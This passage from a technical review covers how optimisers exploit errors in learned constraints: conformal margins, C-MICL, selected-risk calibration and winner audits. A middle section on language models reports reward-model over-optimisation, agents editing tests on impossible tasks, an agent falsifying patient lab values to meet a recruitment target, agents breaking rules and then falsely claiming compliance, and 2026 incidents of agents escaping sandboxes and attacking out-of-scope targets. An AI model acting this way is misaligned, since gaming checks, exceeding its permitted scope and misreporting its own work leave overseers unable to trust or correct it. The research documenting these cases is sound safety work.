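Thind and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment by drawing the objective weights at random, without using the residuals. They tested the reactor and the Williams-Otto plant with two kinds of model, a formula and a neural network, and repeated each of six combinations of problem, model and margin five times. A margin covers a point if it is at least as large as the residual there, so a returned solution is feasible if the margin covers it.

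In all 30 runs, the 90% margin covered 89.5% to 99% of random inputs. At the returned solutions, coverage was below 90% in 26 runs and fell as low as 17%. The main exception was a formula for the reactor with a margin that varied with the estimated size of the error. That margin covered at least 94% of returned solutions in four runs and 80% in the fifth. Ma and Zhao found a similar loss of coverage with learned objectives, where a conformal limit meant to fail for at most 20% of random candidates failed for up to 99% of winners.

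To test whether the models were poor everywhere near the learned boundary, Thind and colleagues collected random points about as close to it as the solver's returned solutions. The margin covered between 79% and 100% of these points. In almost every run, coverage at the returned solutions was 12 to 70 percentage points lower. Being close to the boundary therefore accounts for only a small part of the loss of coverage, and most of it depends on where along the boundary the solver ends up.

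This control does not show whether the solver found unusually lenient errors among ordinary points or moved to places with little data. The objectives were linear, so a typical solution has most of its variables at or near their upper or lower limits. Among 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random over five variables, fewer than one on average would have at least four variables within 5% of a limit. The matched points are near the learned boundary, but few are near a corner of the search space.

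Another part of the study suggests that distance from the data matters a great deal. When the solver had to stay inside the convex hull of the training inputs, an average of 21% of solutions were infeasible on the reactor and 13% on the plant, even at the least restrictive setting. Those rates are less than half of the rates with the conformal margin alone, but errors inside the hull still led to infeasible solutions. Staying inside the hull also made the objective values considerably worse, so part of the improvement may come from searching less hard.

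### Reducing the pressure and raising the coverage

If optimisation pressure causes the loss of coverage, coverage should recover when the pressure falls. Thind and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty that pulled the solver towards a fixed point where the true constraint holds comfortably. As they increased the penalty's weight from zero to 1,000, coverage at the returned solutions rose, and it reached 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. But with a heavy penalty, every objective leads to nearly the same point, so the recovery could reflect the model's accuracy at that point as well as the point's distance from the boundary.

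They also tried raising the coverage target on the reactor. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage over five repetitions with a margin of constant size.

| Target | Formula, random inputs | Formula, returned solutions | Network, random inputs | Network, returned solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 50–68% | 91–96% | 15–51% |
| 90% | 91% | 53–71% | 96–99% | 19–60% |
| 95% | 96% | 58–78% | 96–100% | 46–74% |
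| 99% | 99% | 100% | 99–100% | 76–96% |

At a target of 99%, the formula's margin covered every returned solution, but the objective values were 20% to 26% worse than at 90%. The neural network's margin still fell short of its target, and its objective values were 3% to 12% worse. The network covered random inputs at least as well as the formula at almost every target, but at targets up to 99% it covered the returned solutions less reliably. A comparison on random inputs alone would probably have favoured the network.

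The problems in this study were small, with five variables in the reactor and the plant and eight in the water network, and each had only one learned constraint. The violation rates come from a single kind of model, which was fitted to err on the strict side. The coverage experiment included a neural network with an ordinary squared-error loss, so the effect is not specific to cautious models, but that experiment left out the water network. The water network had the highest violation rate without a margin, even though its learned model was the most accurate.

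## Constraints on language models and AI agents

No formula separates acceptable text from unacceptable text, so developers of language models specify the permitted region indirectly. They train a second model to score responses, limit how far training can move the language model from its starting point, or state rules in words. Learned scores fail under optimisation pressure much as learned constraints do. An AI agent can also read a written rule, restate it correctly and still break it.

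### Over-optimising a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model is trained to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. The language model (the policy) is then trained to produce responses with high scores. The reward model is a learned objective, so optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high.

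Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against a proxy reward model before its responses get worse. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

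They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n−1)/n. If d is the square root of the divergence, the change R in the gold score followed these curves:

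- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means picking from about 150 responses. With 22,000 responses it falls to 0.75, although the proxy's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

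Ordinary selection error cannot explain the decline in the gold score. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would still rise, by half as much as the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that some other effect contributes. One such effect would be errors that grow as the policy moves away from the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists behaviours that raise a proxy's score without improving the response, including padding, agreeing with the user and fabricating reasoning.

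Larger proxies and more data raised gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The decline also appears in some newer methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

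### Limits on divergence

Developers often add a penalty on divergence from the starting policy. If the reward model was trained on responses similar to the starting policy's, the penalty acts as a validity domain. Unlike CPO's trust region, which limits the change in a single update, this penalty limits the total change.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given divergence, it raised policies' proxy scores but not their gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence budget that suits one method may not suit another.

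A divergence budget does not rule out any particular response. If the starting policy gives a harmful response to some prompt once in 1,000 attempts, a new policy that always gives it has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, on that prompt. If the new policy does this on one prompt in 100 and otherwise matches the starting policy, the average divergence is only about 0.07.

The right budget also depends on how much preference data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper bound on the improvement in true reward:

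improvement ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the divergence budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The minimum has a second term because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the others. The policy can do no better than choose the best relevant response among those 2M, and the best of N normally distributed values exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average.

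If every response is relevant to every prompt, 1,000 comparisons support an improvement of at most 3.9σ, and a million support at most 5.4σ, only 38% more. With 1,000 comparisons, increasing the divergence budget beyond about 7.6 does not raise the 3.9σ limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, because it describes the best achievable improvement, and a policy that exceeds the budget can do worse than that. Both studies used a model as the gold standard, so neither measured human satisfaction directly.

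### Learned costs

A single preference label mixes different qualities. Refusing to answer a dangerous question is usually safe but unhelpful, so annotators who give one overall preference have to decide how much each quality matters. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

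A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels fix the cost model's zero point, so that harmful responses should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. Requiring a cost of at most zero is therefore a learned constraint on each response.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to satisfy the constraint, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and trained the policy with a Lagrangian loop. Unlike in the navigation tasks, costs here can be negative, so very safe responses can offset a harmful one. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4. A limit on the average therefore puts no fixed limit on the cost of the worst tenth of responses. Tightening the limit reduces the problem but does not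 remove it.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, with new preference data and new reward and cost models each time. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training set. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original.

Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the Lagrangian method to stop optimisation before the true score declines. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The researchers first train policies without a divergence penalty and use a gold model to find the reward at which true performance peaks. They then train a new policy with the objective of minimising divergence from the starting policy, under the constraint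 that it reaches that reward. Finding the peak requires a gold model or many human judgements, and must be repeated for each new reward model.

It is less clear whether policies over-optimise cost models. In Safe RLHF, a response scores better if the cost model underestimates its harm, as with any penalty on a predicted violation. But the published over-optimisation curves are for rewards or overall preferences, and there appears to be none for a cost model, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Measuring one would require a judge of harm that is independent of the cost model.

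Scores from a learned cost model cannot show whether a policy is safe or has exploited the model's errors. One plot in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) scores responses with the researchers' own trained cost model, so a policy that had exploited that model's errors would look just as safe. The human evaluations of Safe RLHF are better evidence that training reduced harm, but they don't show what would have happened in a longer run against one cost model.

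### Agents and impossible tasks

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a payment system. Many of its limits are written in a prompt or a document, and nothing enforces them unless the tools do. An agent that breaks a rule may have put the task ahead of it, misunderstood it, or been given a badly configured test.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave eight models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written description. Some tasks had one test with a wrong expected value, and others had two tests that contradicted each other. The instructions were to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A model could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions, either by changing the tests or by writing code to fit them.

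On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests fixes to real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of short programming problems with one wrong value.

Misunderstanding could explain some of these passes. A model might take a single unexpected value as a correction to the description, but two contradictory tests cannot both be right. The lower pass rate for contradictory tests fits this explanation, although those tests may also have been harder to pass.

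Prompt wording had a large effect on the short problems. When the tests were contradictory, GPT-5 passed 92% of these problems under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. A similar change on the SWE-bench tasks reduced its pass rate only from 66% to 54%, so unclear instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A conventional solver can report that a problem has no feasible solution. Zhong and colleagues gave language models a similar option, to stop and ask for human help. On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this reduced the rate at which models broke instructions from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but the effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers made the tasks impossible on purpose, so the rates do not show how often models break instructions in ordinary programming.

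### Agents with a performance target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 scenarios in which a numerical target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent has a target of recruiting 50 patients for a clinical trial and must follow the medical criteria. Only 30 patients qualify, and another 25 have a laboratory result just above the cut-off. One model, without evidence, called those results probable data entry errors and overwrote them.

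That agent exploited a boundary error in the same sense that a solver does. The screening program checked only the number in the file, but the true constraint applied to the patient's actual result. By changing the file, the agent satisfied the program and moved closer to its target.

Each scenario has one version that requires meeting the target and one that only presents it as desirable. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as a violation. The table gives violation rates for six of the 12 models in the current version of the study, which covers models from 2026.

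| Model | Overall | Target desirable | Target demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

An agent might read a demand for 50 patients as an order that overrides the rules, but that cannot explain the violations in the other version, where three of these models broke the rules more often.

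Li and colleagues also asked each model to judge its own runs afterwards. Together, the models rated 247 of the 298 violations (83%) as unethical. This suggests that the models generally understood the rules, but it is easier to recognise a violation when asked to look for one than in the middle of a task.

Models manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, although the two tasks were nearly identical. No human checked the scores, but in 96.5% of runs at least three of the four judges agreed on whether a violation had occurred.

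### Persistence and the place of the rule

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters where an agent finds a rule. It used 97 office scenarios in which the agent cannot finish its task without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one because the second signatory is away for the day. The agent can comply only by leaving the task unfinished and reporting back.

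The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document. In some runs, to make the agent more persistent, the researchers also told it to continue until it had finished and sent up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. A program detected violations by checking whether the agent had changed anything it was supposed to leave alone. The table gives the average violation rates for 12 open models.

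| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The averages hide large differences between models. With persistence, the violation rate for rules in documents ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

In runs with persistence, 98.3% of document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool's output. In 87 of 98 sampled cases, the agent had written the rule down before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as justification, so some may have mistakenly thought that the user's request could override the document. The users had no authority to lift the rules.

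The reminders do not explain all of the increase either. Half of the additional violations came before the first reminder, when the agent had received only the initial instructions to finish. In a sample of 91 violations in runs with reminders, the agent interpreted a reminder as permission from the user in only four.

Agents' own reports of what they had done were unreliable. In a sample of 178 violations that occurred only with persistence, agents falsely claimed in 60 of the final reports that they had complied. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models and used only one agent program, so the rates may differ for other models and programs.

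Measured violation rates also depend on what the checks can detect. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested security agents on 30 tasks, with and without a stated limit on which systems they could touch. When the limit was stated, automatic checks found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. Adding a judge that read the whole run raised the range to 13.3% to 65.6%.

### Cases from 2026

Rule-breaking has become common enough to affect measurements of what models can do. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. It calls this the model's time horizon. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested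 with the same agent program. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures robust. The model gained on the objective by breaking a limit when it used a forbidden method. Its exploitation of bugs was partly the test's fault, because the checks accepted solutions that the test's designers meant to exclude. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect the cheating rate, so misunderstanding may account for some cases.

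Persistence and impossible tasks also contributed to a real incident, in which OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's August report, the agents rarely gave up and increasingly turned to forbidden methods on tasks they could not solve. The evaluation was flawed because it included impossible tasks and failed to contain the agents, but these flaws do not explain why the agents kept going instead of stopping.

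On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The network restrictions had a gap, so the enforced limit was looser than the intended one. The published account does not establish whether the connection helped the agent with its task or whether the agent understood that it was forbidden.

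OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In tests, the model sometimes continued without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. This behaviour fits the pattern in Unfinished-Bench, but the reports give no violation rates or test designs, so misunderstanding or faulty tests could also explain it.

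The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity tasks with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests.

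In some tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets that were not listed as in scope, even though its instructions stated that anything unlisted was off limits. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nothing explicitly forbade it, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for those runs. AISI notes that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation, but still counts the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

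OpenAI plans to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra became worse at staying within its limits. By the end of September, it had paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

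## Margins, calibration and checks on the chosen solution

An unnecessary margin makes the answer worse. In the running example, a margin of 0.1 moves the answer from x = 1 to x = 0.9 and raises the objective from 1 to 1.21. If somebody has set the limit at 1.2 by mistake when the true limit is 1, the same margin is too small, because the answer is then 1.1. The right margin depends on how wrong the constraint is at the solution the optimiser returns, which is hard to know before solving the problem.

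### Uniform and local margins

A uniform margin tightens the constraint by the same amount everywhere. It has to cover the largest error the optimiser might find, so it costs more than necessary wherever the model is accurate. A local margin grows with the estimated error at each point. Thind and colleagues use a formula that mixes the two:

m(x) = η(1 − θ + θσ(x)/σ̄)

Here σ(x) is the estimated size of the error at x, and σ̄ is the median of these estimates. The parameter η sets the overall size of the margin, and θ ranges from 0 for a uniform margin to 1 for a fully local one. With η = 0.1 and θ = 0.5, the margin is 0.2 where the estimated error is three times the median, and 0.075 where it is half the median.

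The error estimates usually come from a second model, which can also be wrong where data are sparse. Thind and colleagues used held-out problems to choose the mix of uniform and local margins. They selected a uniform margin in 22 of 24 cases on the methane reactor, but on the Williams-Otto plant all 16 selected margins were at least partly local.

### Robust and chance constraints

A robust constraint must hold for every possible value of the uncertain data. Suppose the true limit in the running example is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The robust answer is then x = 0.8, where the objective is 1.44.

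A chance constraint has to hold only with a stated probability. At 95% it allows x = 0.82, with an objective of 1.39, and at 75% it allows x = 0.9, with an objective of 1.21. Using a chance constraint requires knowing the distribution of the error, whereas a robust constraint requires only its range. A chance constraint also doesn't limit how large a violation can be when one occurs. If a problem has six constraints that each hold independently with probability 95%, the probability that all six hold together is only about 74%.

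In this example the uncertainty is the same whichever x the optimiser picks, which is not true of the errors in a learned constraint.

### Ensembles

Maragno and colleagues train many models, each on a different random sample of the data, and require the solution to satisfy the constraint under a chosen share of them. Suppose the limit in the running example is estimated by ten models as 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03, 1.05, 1.08 and 1.12. The average is about 1, but if x must be within the limit for nine of the ten models, it can be at most 0.93. Predictions tend to vary more between models where data are sparse, so this method usually leaves a larger margin there.

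The models learn from the same records, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. If they all leave out an important variable, their predictions for a bad solution may agree closely. Each model also adds its own copy of the constraint to the optimisation problem, which can make the problem much slower to solve.

### Split conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the margin from errors on data that the model has not seen. For 90% coverage, the procedure is:

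1. Set aside m data points for calibration and fit the model to the rest.
2. Calculate the residual at each calibration point.
3. Sort the residuals from lowest to highest.
4. Take the residual at position 0.9(m + 1), rounded up.
5. Add it to the learned constraint as a margin.

With 19 calibration points, the margin is the 18th smallest residual. A new point from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that its residual is no larger than the margin. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, although a poor model will have a larger margin.

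The new point must come from the same source as the calibration points, but a solver's answer does not, because the solver picks it using both the objective and the margin.

### C-MICL and its guarantee

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* introduced C-MICL, which combines conformal calibration with a local margin. One model predicts the outcome and a second predicts the size of the first model's error. Calibration divides each actual error by its predicted size and sets q so that 90% of these ratios are no larger than q. The solver may choose a solution only if every outcome within q times the predicted error of the prediction is permitted.

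Suppose a reactor must produce at least 50 units, the model predicts 53, and q is 1.8. If the predicted error is 1.5, the interval starts at 50.3 and C-MICL accepts the solution. If the predicted error is 2, the interval starts at 49.4 and C-MICL rejects it. For classifiers, C-MICL needs no second model because it calibrates the classifier's score for each class.

Under an assumption of conditional independence, any solution that C-MICL accepts is provably feasible with probability at least 90%. The proof starts from intervals calibrated to contain the true value for at least 90% of truly feasible points and at least 90% of truly infeasible ones. The assumption is that, within each group, acceptance by C-MICL does not change the chance that a point's interval contains the true value. At least 90% of accepted points therefore have intervals that contain the true value. These points are feasible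 because the intervals of accepted points lie entirely within the permitted range.

Taken literally, the independence assumption implies that C-MICL never accepts an infeasible point, which is more than the theorem is meant to prove. If C-MICL accepts an infeasible point, the interval is inside the permitted range but the true value is outside it, so the interval cannot contain the true value. Acceptance and coverage therefore never occur together among infeasible points. Two events that never occur together can be independent only if one of them has probability zero. Coverage has a probability of at least 90%, so acceptance must have probability zero.

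The C-MICL paper calls the assumption reasonable but acknowledges that it could fail if the feasible region favours areas where coverage is poor. It also argues that some such assumption is necessary, because the calibration data help to define the region the solver searches. To support the assumption, the paper reports coverage at 1,000 new random points in the reactor problem. With a neural network, coverage was 95% for feasible points and 89% for infeasible ones. These figures do not test the assumption, because they do not compare coverage at the points C-MICL accepts with coverage at those it rejects.

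Their tests on returned solutions are more relevant. On 100 versions of the reactor problem with different costs, C-MICL met the 90% target for feasible solutions with each of four types of model. No single model without a margin did so, and ensembles of up to 50 models came close only when the models were neural networks. With neural networks, C-MICL was about a hundred times as fast as the ensembles, but its objective values were about 7% worse.

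On a food basket problem, C-MICL was the only method to reach the target, and the methods' objective values differed by about 1%. The palatability scores used as the ground truth came from a larger neural network that the researchers had trained on all 5,000 baskets, not from people tasting the food.

### Different results on the same reactor

Thind and colleagues give a counterexample on the unit square in which every returned solution can be infeasible despite 90% coverage. This is consistent with C-MICL's theorem, because the theorem's independence assumption fails in that example.

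When calibration data come from the wrong source, a known remedy is to give more weight to the points that resemble the new ones. Thind and colleagues prove that the standard form of this weighting cannot work if the learned constraint is active at the solution. In their counterexample, the solver always returns a point with v exactly equal to 0.1. A random point has probability zero of landing on that line, so no finite weights can make a random sample represent the returned points. In their certification tests, the constraint was active at 64% of returned solutions on the reactor and 70% on the Williams-Otto plant.

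They also tested C-MICL's type of margin on the same methane reactor, with much worse results than its developers had reported.

| | C-MICL's own test | Coverage test by Thind and colleagues | Equal-cost test by Thind and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Neural network and three tree-based models | Neural network | Formula fitted to err on the strict side |
| Objectives | 100 at random | 5 × 100, drawn as for C-MICL | 5 × 200, some steering the solver towards large errors |
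| Returned solutions | At least 90% feasible | 17–46% covered | 67% feasible |

The objectives may explain the poor result in the equal-cost test, but not in the coverage test, where Thind and colleagues drew the objectives the same way as C-MICL's developers. One badly trained network is also an unlikely explanation, because they retrained the network for each of the five repetitions. Coverage can understate feasibility, because an uncovered solution inside the learned boundary may still be feasible.

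The solvers also differed. C-MICL's developers solved each problem to within 1% of the global optimum, while Thind and colleagues ran a local solver from 12 starting points. C-MICL's developers also added random noise to their data, which would have enlarged the margin, and judged feasibility without the noise. Neither study varied these features separately, so it is unclear why their results differed. A user of C-MICL should check some returned solutions before assuming that its 90% rate will carry over to a new problem.

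### Selected-risk calibration

Thind and colleagues propose selected-risk calibration (SRC), which measures how often the solver's answers are infeasible. It suits a model that will be used for many problems with the same constraint but different objectives. For a target risk of 12% and a chosen target cost, meaning the average loss in objective value that the user will accept, their tests followed these steps:

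1. Take five margin shapes, from uniform to fully local, and adjust the size of each on 100 sample objectives until its cost is within 1% of the target.
2. Solve 300 new objectives with each shape, check the returned solutions in the simulator and keep the shape with the fewest violations.
3. Fix that margin, solve another 300 objectives and count the true violations.
4. Certify the margin if there are at most 19 violations, and otherwise reject it.

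The user can repeat this for several target costs and choose the certified margin with the lowest cost. If none passes, SRC abstains. A problem counts as a violation if the solver finds no solution.

A risk of 12% would produce about 36 violations in 300 problems, but the threshold was 19. The researchers certified margins at 40 combinations of run and target cost and wanted at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any of them, so they allowed each one an error probability of 0.125%. With only one margin to certify, the threshold could have been 26.

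The guarantee makes no assumption about the model's errors, but it covers only the tested combination of model, margin and solver. It also requires future objectives to come from the same distribution as the sample, which in these tests was an equal mixture of five families. The guarantee covers only the average risk across that mixture, so an average of 12% could mean a violation rate of 60% in one family and none in the other four.

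SRC certified 28 of the 40 margins. Thind and colleagues checked 22 of these on 200 new objectives each, and the highest violation rate was 5.0%. They also checked eight of the 12 rejected margins, and the violation rates were between 13% and 20%. In two of the 16 runs, SRC certified nothing at any target cost.

Repeating the certification of all 40 margins changed only one decision, for the margin with the 5.0% rate. That margin had 18 violations in the original set of 300 and 28 in the repeat. Its violation rate over all 800 checks was 7%, so it was probably within the target and the second decision was probably overcautious.

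Each target cost required 1,800 simulator calls, 1,500 to choose the shape and 300 to certify it. A user who chose the shape in advance would need only the 300 for certification. A related comparison used only 1,000 training inputs, so choosing and certifying a shape can require more simulations than training. For a user with only a few hundred problems to solve, checking every answer directly would take fewer simulator calls, provided there is time to wait for the simulator.

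A stricter risk target requires more checks. Showing with 95% confidence that a single margin's risk is at most 1% requires about 300 problems, all of which must turn out feasible. Showing that it is at most 0.1% requires about 3,000.

### Methods at equal cost

The certified margins were simple. Thind and colleagues also tested a more elaborate correction, which they did not certify. They fitted it to errors at random inputs, at points near the learned boundary and at solutions the solver had returned. To compare it with other methods, they adjusted each method until its average cost matched that of C-MICL at its published setting. The table gives the percentage of returned solutions that violated the true constraint. A few figures are averages over fewer than five runs.

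| Method | Methane reactor | Williams-Otto plant | Hanoi water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRC's correction | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| C-MICL | 33 | 34 | 44 |
| C-MICL with extra data | 12 | 23 | 43 |
| Ensemble | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Larger uniform margin | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Higher coverage target | 29 | 20 | 8 |

SRC's correction had no more violations than the baseline in 57 of 62 comparisons across three budgets and all the baselines. With a quarter of the budget, it still had a violation rate of 42% on the reactor, so it would have failed certification.

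Part of the advantage of SRC's correction came from additional data, the true values at 2,100 returned and near-boundary points. Giving C-MICL's error model the same points cut the method's violation rate from 33% to 12% on the reactor but hardly changed it on the water network. The ensemble did slightly better than SRC's correction on the water network, where the learned model was already very accurate.

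### Auditing the winner

Ma and Zhao propose a similar check for a model that picks the best of many candidates. In each round, the auditor draws a new pool, has the model pick a winner and evaluates only that winner. If 300 rounds produce no badly overrated winner, the failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. With 100 candidates per pool, the model scores 30,000 candidates, but the auditor needs only 300 true evaluations.

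Checking random candidates is much less efficient than checking winners. If a model badly overrates a share p of candidates, the probability that the winner of a pool of 100 is badly overrated can be nearly 100p. To show that at most 1% of winners are badly overrated, an auditor would have to show that p is at most 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 random checks without a failure.

An audit of random candidates can also reject a safe model. One cautious model in Ma and Zhao's tests overrated 4.8% of random candidates but none of the winners. In another test, they used 120 true evaluations of winners to set a minimum value that at least 80% of winners should reach. At most 15% fell below it in any of 16 configurations, whereas up to 99% had fallen below the corresponding conformal limit, which was based on random candidates.

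These audits do not show whether the model missed a much better candidate. To find out, the auditor can compare each winner with a fresh candidate, which takes two evaluations per round. With pools of 100 candidates and a permitted failure rate of 10%, this needs at least 5,990 evaluations even if no fresh candidate beats a winner by more than the tolerance. Ma and Zhao prove that no other type of audit can give this guarantee with substantially fewer evaluations in the worst case.

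An audit applies only to the model, pool size and source of candidates that the auditor tested. The auditor has to repeat it if the model is retrained or the definition of a good candidate changes. Ma and Zhao changed the objective and repeated the audit in 24 tests, and the new minimum value held at the intended rate in all of them.

### Refitting near the solution

With only one problem to solve, the user has no sample of solutions to audit, but can evaluate the answer and refit the model if it is wrong. In the earlier example, the true constraint was x² ≤ 1, and a straight line fitted to data between 0 and 0.6 wrongly permitted x = 1.77. Suppose the user instead moves a short distance beyond the data and measures x² = 0.81 at x = 0.9. A line through this point and the one at 0.6 puts the limit at about x = 1.027. Measuring there gives x² = 1.054, slightly above the permitted 1. A line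 through the last two points moves the limit to x = 0.9986, where x² is 0.997 and the constraint is met.

This took three new measurements, one of which violated the constraint. Such a violation is acceptable in a simulator but may not be in an experiment on a patient or a machine. The C-MICL paper notes that established methods of this type usually also assume noise-free data and a differentiable model.

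Ma and Zhao's results support correcting the model where it predicts the best outcomes. In simulations, they corrected the predictions of models that had failed the test for missed candidates, starting with the highest predictions. The models passed after 50 to 530 corrections. When predictions were corrected at random instead, no model had passed after 6,400.

Training a model from the start only on candidates it expects to be good can be inefficient. On one simulated task, a model trained this way needed 1,800 labelled candidates before it could pass, compared with 600 under uniform sampling, because its training data provided too little evidence that the remaining candidates were worse.

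In *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026) refit the model without collecting new data. At each step, DCL takes the data points nearest the current solution and tries models of increasing complexity on samples of increasing size. It keeps the model with the lowest held-out error, finds the best solution within the convex hull of the selected data and repeats from there.

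A test of DCL used a problem with a curved constraint, a true optimum of 0 and 100 noisy data points. A single polynomial fitted to all the data led the solver to an objective value of −11,614 and a constraint violation of more than 32,000. DCL's 30 solutions were far better, but only six satisfied the true constraint. The best of those six had an objective value of 0.047.

All six were among the 16 solutions whose local models had a low held-out error, but the other ten violated the constraint, in one case by more than 5. A user who could not evaluate the true constraint could not reliably tell the six from the ten. The single polynomial also appears to have had no validity domain, so the hull may account for much of DCL's improvement.

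On the food basket problem, DCL used small decision trees and much smaller optimisation problems to find the same basket as a neural network trained on all the data. Two of its ten iterations reached that basket, and the other eight gave baskets that cost up to 7% more. Öztekin and colleagues acknowledge that DCL does not certify feasibility and has no proof of convergence. Its solutions also tend to move back and forth near the learned boundary, so its stopping rule rarely takes effect.

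### Training models to be cautious

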